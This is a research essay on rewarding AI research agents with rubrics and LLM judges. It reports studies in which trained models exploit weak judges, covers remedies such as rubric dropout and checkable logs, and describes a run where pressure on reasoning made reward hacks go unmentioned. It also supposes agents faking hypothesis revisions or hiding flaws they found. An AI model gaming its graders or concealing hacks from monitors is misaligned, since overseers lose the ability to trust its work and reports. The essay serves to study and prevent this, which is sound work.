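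Experts and the judge ranked the same attempts at several tasks. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the same order if there were no ties. Two experts agreed on about 65% of pairs, and two gradings by the judge agreed on about 83%. The judge is therefore much better at agreeing with itself than with people. (The team chose tasks where this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.)

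In a separate test, the team selected cases where the judge strongly favored Faraday. Experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both Claude's and GPT-5.5's in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This suggests that the judge's strongest preferences reflect something experts value. As the team acknowledges, it doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday on average.

### Showing the agent the rubric

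An agent can also use a rubric without any training. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* presents AutoSciRub, a system that writes a rubric before the research begins. It breaks a vague request into specific goals, then uses the relevant literature and available data to turn those goals into checkable criteria. The agent follows the rubric as it works, then checks its report and files against the rubric and revises whatever falls short.

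AutoSciRub gives the agent a to-do list of criteria. This raised scores on the ResearchClawBench benchmark by an average of 2.08 points across three models and 2.95 points across three harnesses, and by an average of 16.8 points on 20 tasks from another benchmark, AstaBench. A to-do list carries less risk than a reward because the model's weights don't change. An agent can still write a sentence for each criterion instead of doing the work, but it isn't trained over thousands of rounds to do so.

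Instructions did not help in every setting. Inherent's team had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final prompt warned against the faults the judge had found, but GPT-5.5 did not score meaningfully better with it.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues rewarded a model for research plans instead of completed research. They used language models to extract a research goal and ten rubric items from each of thousands of papers. The model being trained saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans using the rubric, and gave credit for an item only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general rules, such as having no overlooked flaws.

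Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals. So rewarding written text can lead to real improvement, at least in the text. But early in the project, the plans also became much longer. A longer plan is likely to cover more rubric items, and language model judges tend to favor length, so Goel and colleagues penalized any plan above a strict length limit.

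A length limit doesn't solve the larger problem that promising an experiment takes almost no work. A plan for the invented optimizer comparison could promise equal tuning, eight seeds and an ablation in one sentence. Carrying it out would take 28 extra runs, and nobody in this study ran the planned experiments.

### When a judge's mistakes become the target

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a model learns to exploit its judge. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. They then checked the training judge against a stronger panel:

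1. After every 25 training steps, the model answers the same 300 questions in each subject.
2. The training judge marks each rubric item, and software finds the items that have gained credit since the last check.
3. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers using the same rubric.
4. The exploitation rate is the share of the newly credited items that all three reject, weighted by the importance of each item.

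| Training judge | Agreement with the panel (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. That share could rise even if the model weren't exploiting the judge more, because once real progress stops, the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credit it gives. But other evidence suggests that the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

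The judges made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it had to state, or when it was on the right topic but missed the specific point. A judge of research could easily make the same mistakes. If a criterion requires a tuned baseline and several seeds, for example, the judge might give credit for the seeds alone.

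Even with the stronger training judge, training made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while evaluators who judged overall quality without it preferred the original model's. Most of the gains were on criteria about whether something is present. Many items in conduct rubrics are of this kind, such as whether a paper includes an ablation or error bars, so an agent might learn to add more ablations and error bars without making them useful.

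These results also cast doubt on hiding the rubric as a defense. The models in this study didn't see their rubrics during training either, yet they learned to exploit the judge. A model can learn from its rewards alone which habits earn credit, especially when many tasks have similar criteria. Inherent's team hopes judging each whole run afterward gives an agent a less fixed target. That may help, but all of Faraday's tasks use the same five kinds of score.

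### Changing the target

One remedy is to use different criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is missing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric before calculating the reward. It scored all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, which kept their scores comparable.

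Researchers trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check progress on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout raised the stronger judge's scores late in training, by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science one.

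Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout raised the model's late average from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping that run at its peak would have worked better than dropout.

To find the right time, a developer needs a measure that training hasn't distorted. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They had the trained model answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. This signal closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 training steps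 of their peak.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria all reward error bars and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the stronger judge's scores further. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* instead updates the rubrics during training, using newly found information and comparisons between the model's answers.

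These tests of dropout involved answering questions, so its effect on agents that run experiments is unknown. A developer who tried dropout on such agents should probably keep the integrity criteria at every step. Otherwise, training would sometimes reward a run with invented results because the criterion that would have caught them was missing.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

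The methods above reward answers, plans and experiments. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge that reads the whole trajectory may grade the reasoning too.

A result in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggests that process scores may become less reliable when trained against. Google analyzed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking (taking a shortcut to get a high score) became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

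The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, of which 11 were silent and 89 were openly discussed. If the total rose by 26%, it ended with 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 were open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth.

In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the other run. Though this is only one pair of runs, it shows how a measure of honest reasoning can improve while behavior gets worse.

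The same could happen to a grader of research conduct. The most common fault that Fei and colleagues' judge found was that an agent discovered a serious flaw and didn't fix it. This is often easy to spot because the agent writes the flaw down. If training penalized this fault, an agent could learn to fix the flaw or to leave it unmentioned. Leaving it unmentioned takes far less work, and would also make the fault harder for people to find. Faraday's judge reads the full record of each run, so training against that judge may create similar pressure if the record includes the agent's reasoning.

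### Rewarding files or words

These cases suggest that rewarding acts that leave checkable files is safer than rewarding what an agent writes about its reasoning. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained the same agent with each kind of reward and compared the results. Faraday's reward mixes the two, so its gains don't show which is safer.

Scores based on logs are likely to survive training better than scores based on reports because they are harder to fake. Suppose a developer rewards the agent in the optimizer example for taking chance into account. If the judge reads the report, the agent can earn the reward by writing a paragraph about random variation. If software counts completed training runs in a log that the agent can't edit, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to do the runs with different random seeds.

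A reward can also depend on whether the agent's words are supported by a record it didn't write. *SciLENS* (2026) trains agents that search the literature, and rewards reasoning steps and conclusions that follow strictly from the material their tools retrieved. This reward is harder to game than one for sounding careful, although a judge still has to decide whether a conclusion follows.

Checkable files don't guarantee good research. An agent rewarded for every seed or ablation could run dozens of them on a trivial question, without faking any, and produce nothing useful.

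Hypothesis revision is probably the easiest element to fake under training, because most of the evidence for it is in the agent's own words. An agent rewarded for changing its mind could start with a hypothesis it expects to fail, run a test, and then announce the conclusion it favored all along. The record would still contain the dated prediction, contrary evidence and revision that a good record should have.

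One way to reduce this risk is to reward accurate predictions instead of revisions. Before an experiment, the agent gives a probability for a result that software can check, such as the new optimizer winning by at least 0.005 over eight fresh seeds. The penalty is

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the chance is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says so, and 0.33 if it claims 0.9. It therefore does best by reporting its real belief. The developer would have to choose the questions, however, because an agent that picks its own could predict only things that are almost certain.
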